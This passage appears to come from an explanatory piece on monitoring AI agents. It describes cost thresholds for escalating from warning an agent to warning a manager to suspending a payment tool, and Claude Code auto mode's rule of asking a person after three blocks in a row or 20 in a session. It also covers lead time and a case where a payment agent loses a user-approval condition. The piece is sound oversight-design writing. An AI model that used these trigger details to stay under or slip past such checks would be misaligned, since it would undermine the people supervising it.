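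The cost rule gives each recipient a different threshold. Suppose again that a violation costs $1,000. A message to the agent might cost 10 cents and prevent one violation in ten, which gives a threshold of 0.1%. With the earlier figures, the threshold for warning a manager is 2%. Suspending the payment tool might cost $45 in delays and prevent 90% of violations, which gives a threshold of 5%. As the risk rises, the monitor would first warn the agent, then warn the manager, and finally suspend the tool. These figures are invented, and a company would have to measure its own, especially how often a warning to the agent works.

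Claude Code's auto mode already uses a sequence of this kind, though it counts blocked actions instead of near misses. When the check blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks a person, or ends the run if nobody is available.

Lead time can rule out some recipients. If the purchasing agent could use up its record limit in seconds, a program should slow the queries. If the agent has three hours of spending left, the warning can go to the agent, with the policy check as a backstop. A manager needs a warning only if a refusal would leave a job half finished. A warning about a rise in daily spending over several months should go to a person, because neither the agent nor a program can decide whether the company wants the increase.

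Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends closer monitoring where the stakes are high, where the action is irreversible and where the agent has many tools and a long memory. An automatic restriction is most justified when the lead time is short and the action is irreversible, even if it causes many false alarms. When a worker agent holds a payment tool and has lost the condition that the user must approve each payment, a program should suspend the tool immediately and then ask the user about that payment, since a false alarm would delay the supplier's money by only an hour.

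Restricting the agent can't help meet a deadline, so the monitor can remind the agent first and then, when two hours are left, ask a person to send the confirmation.
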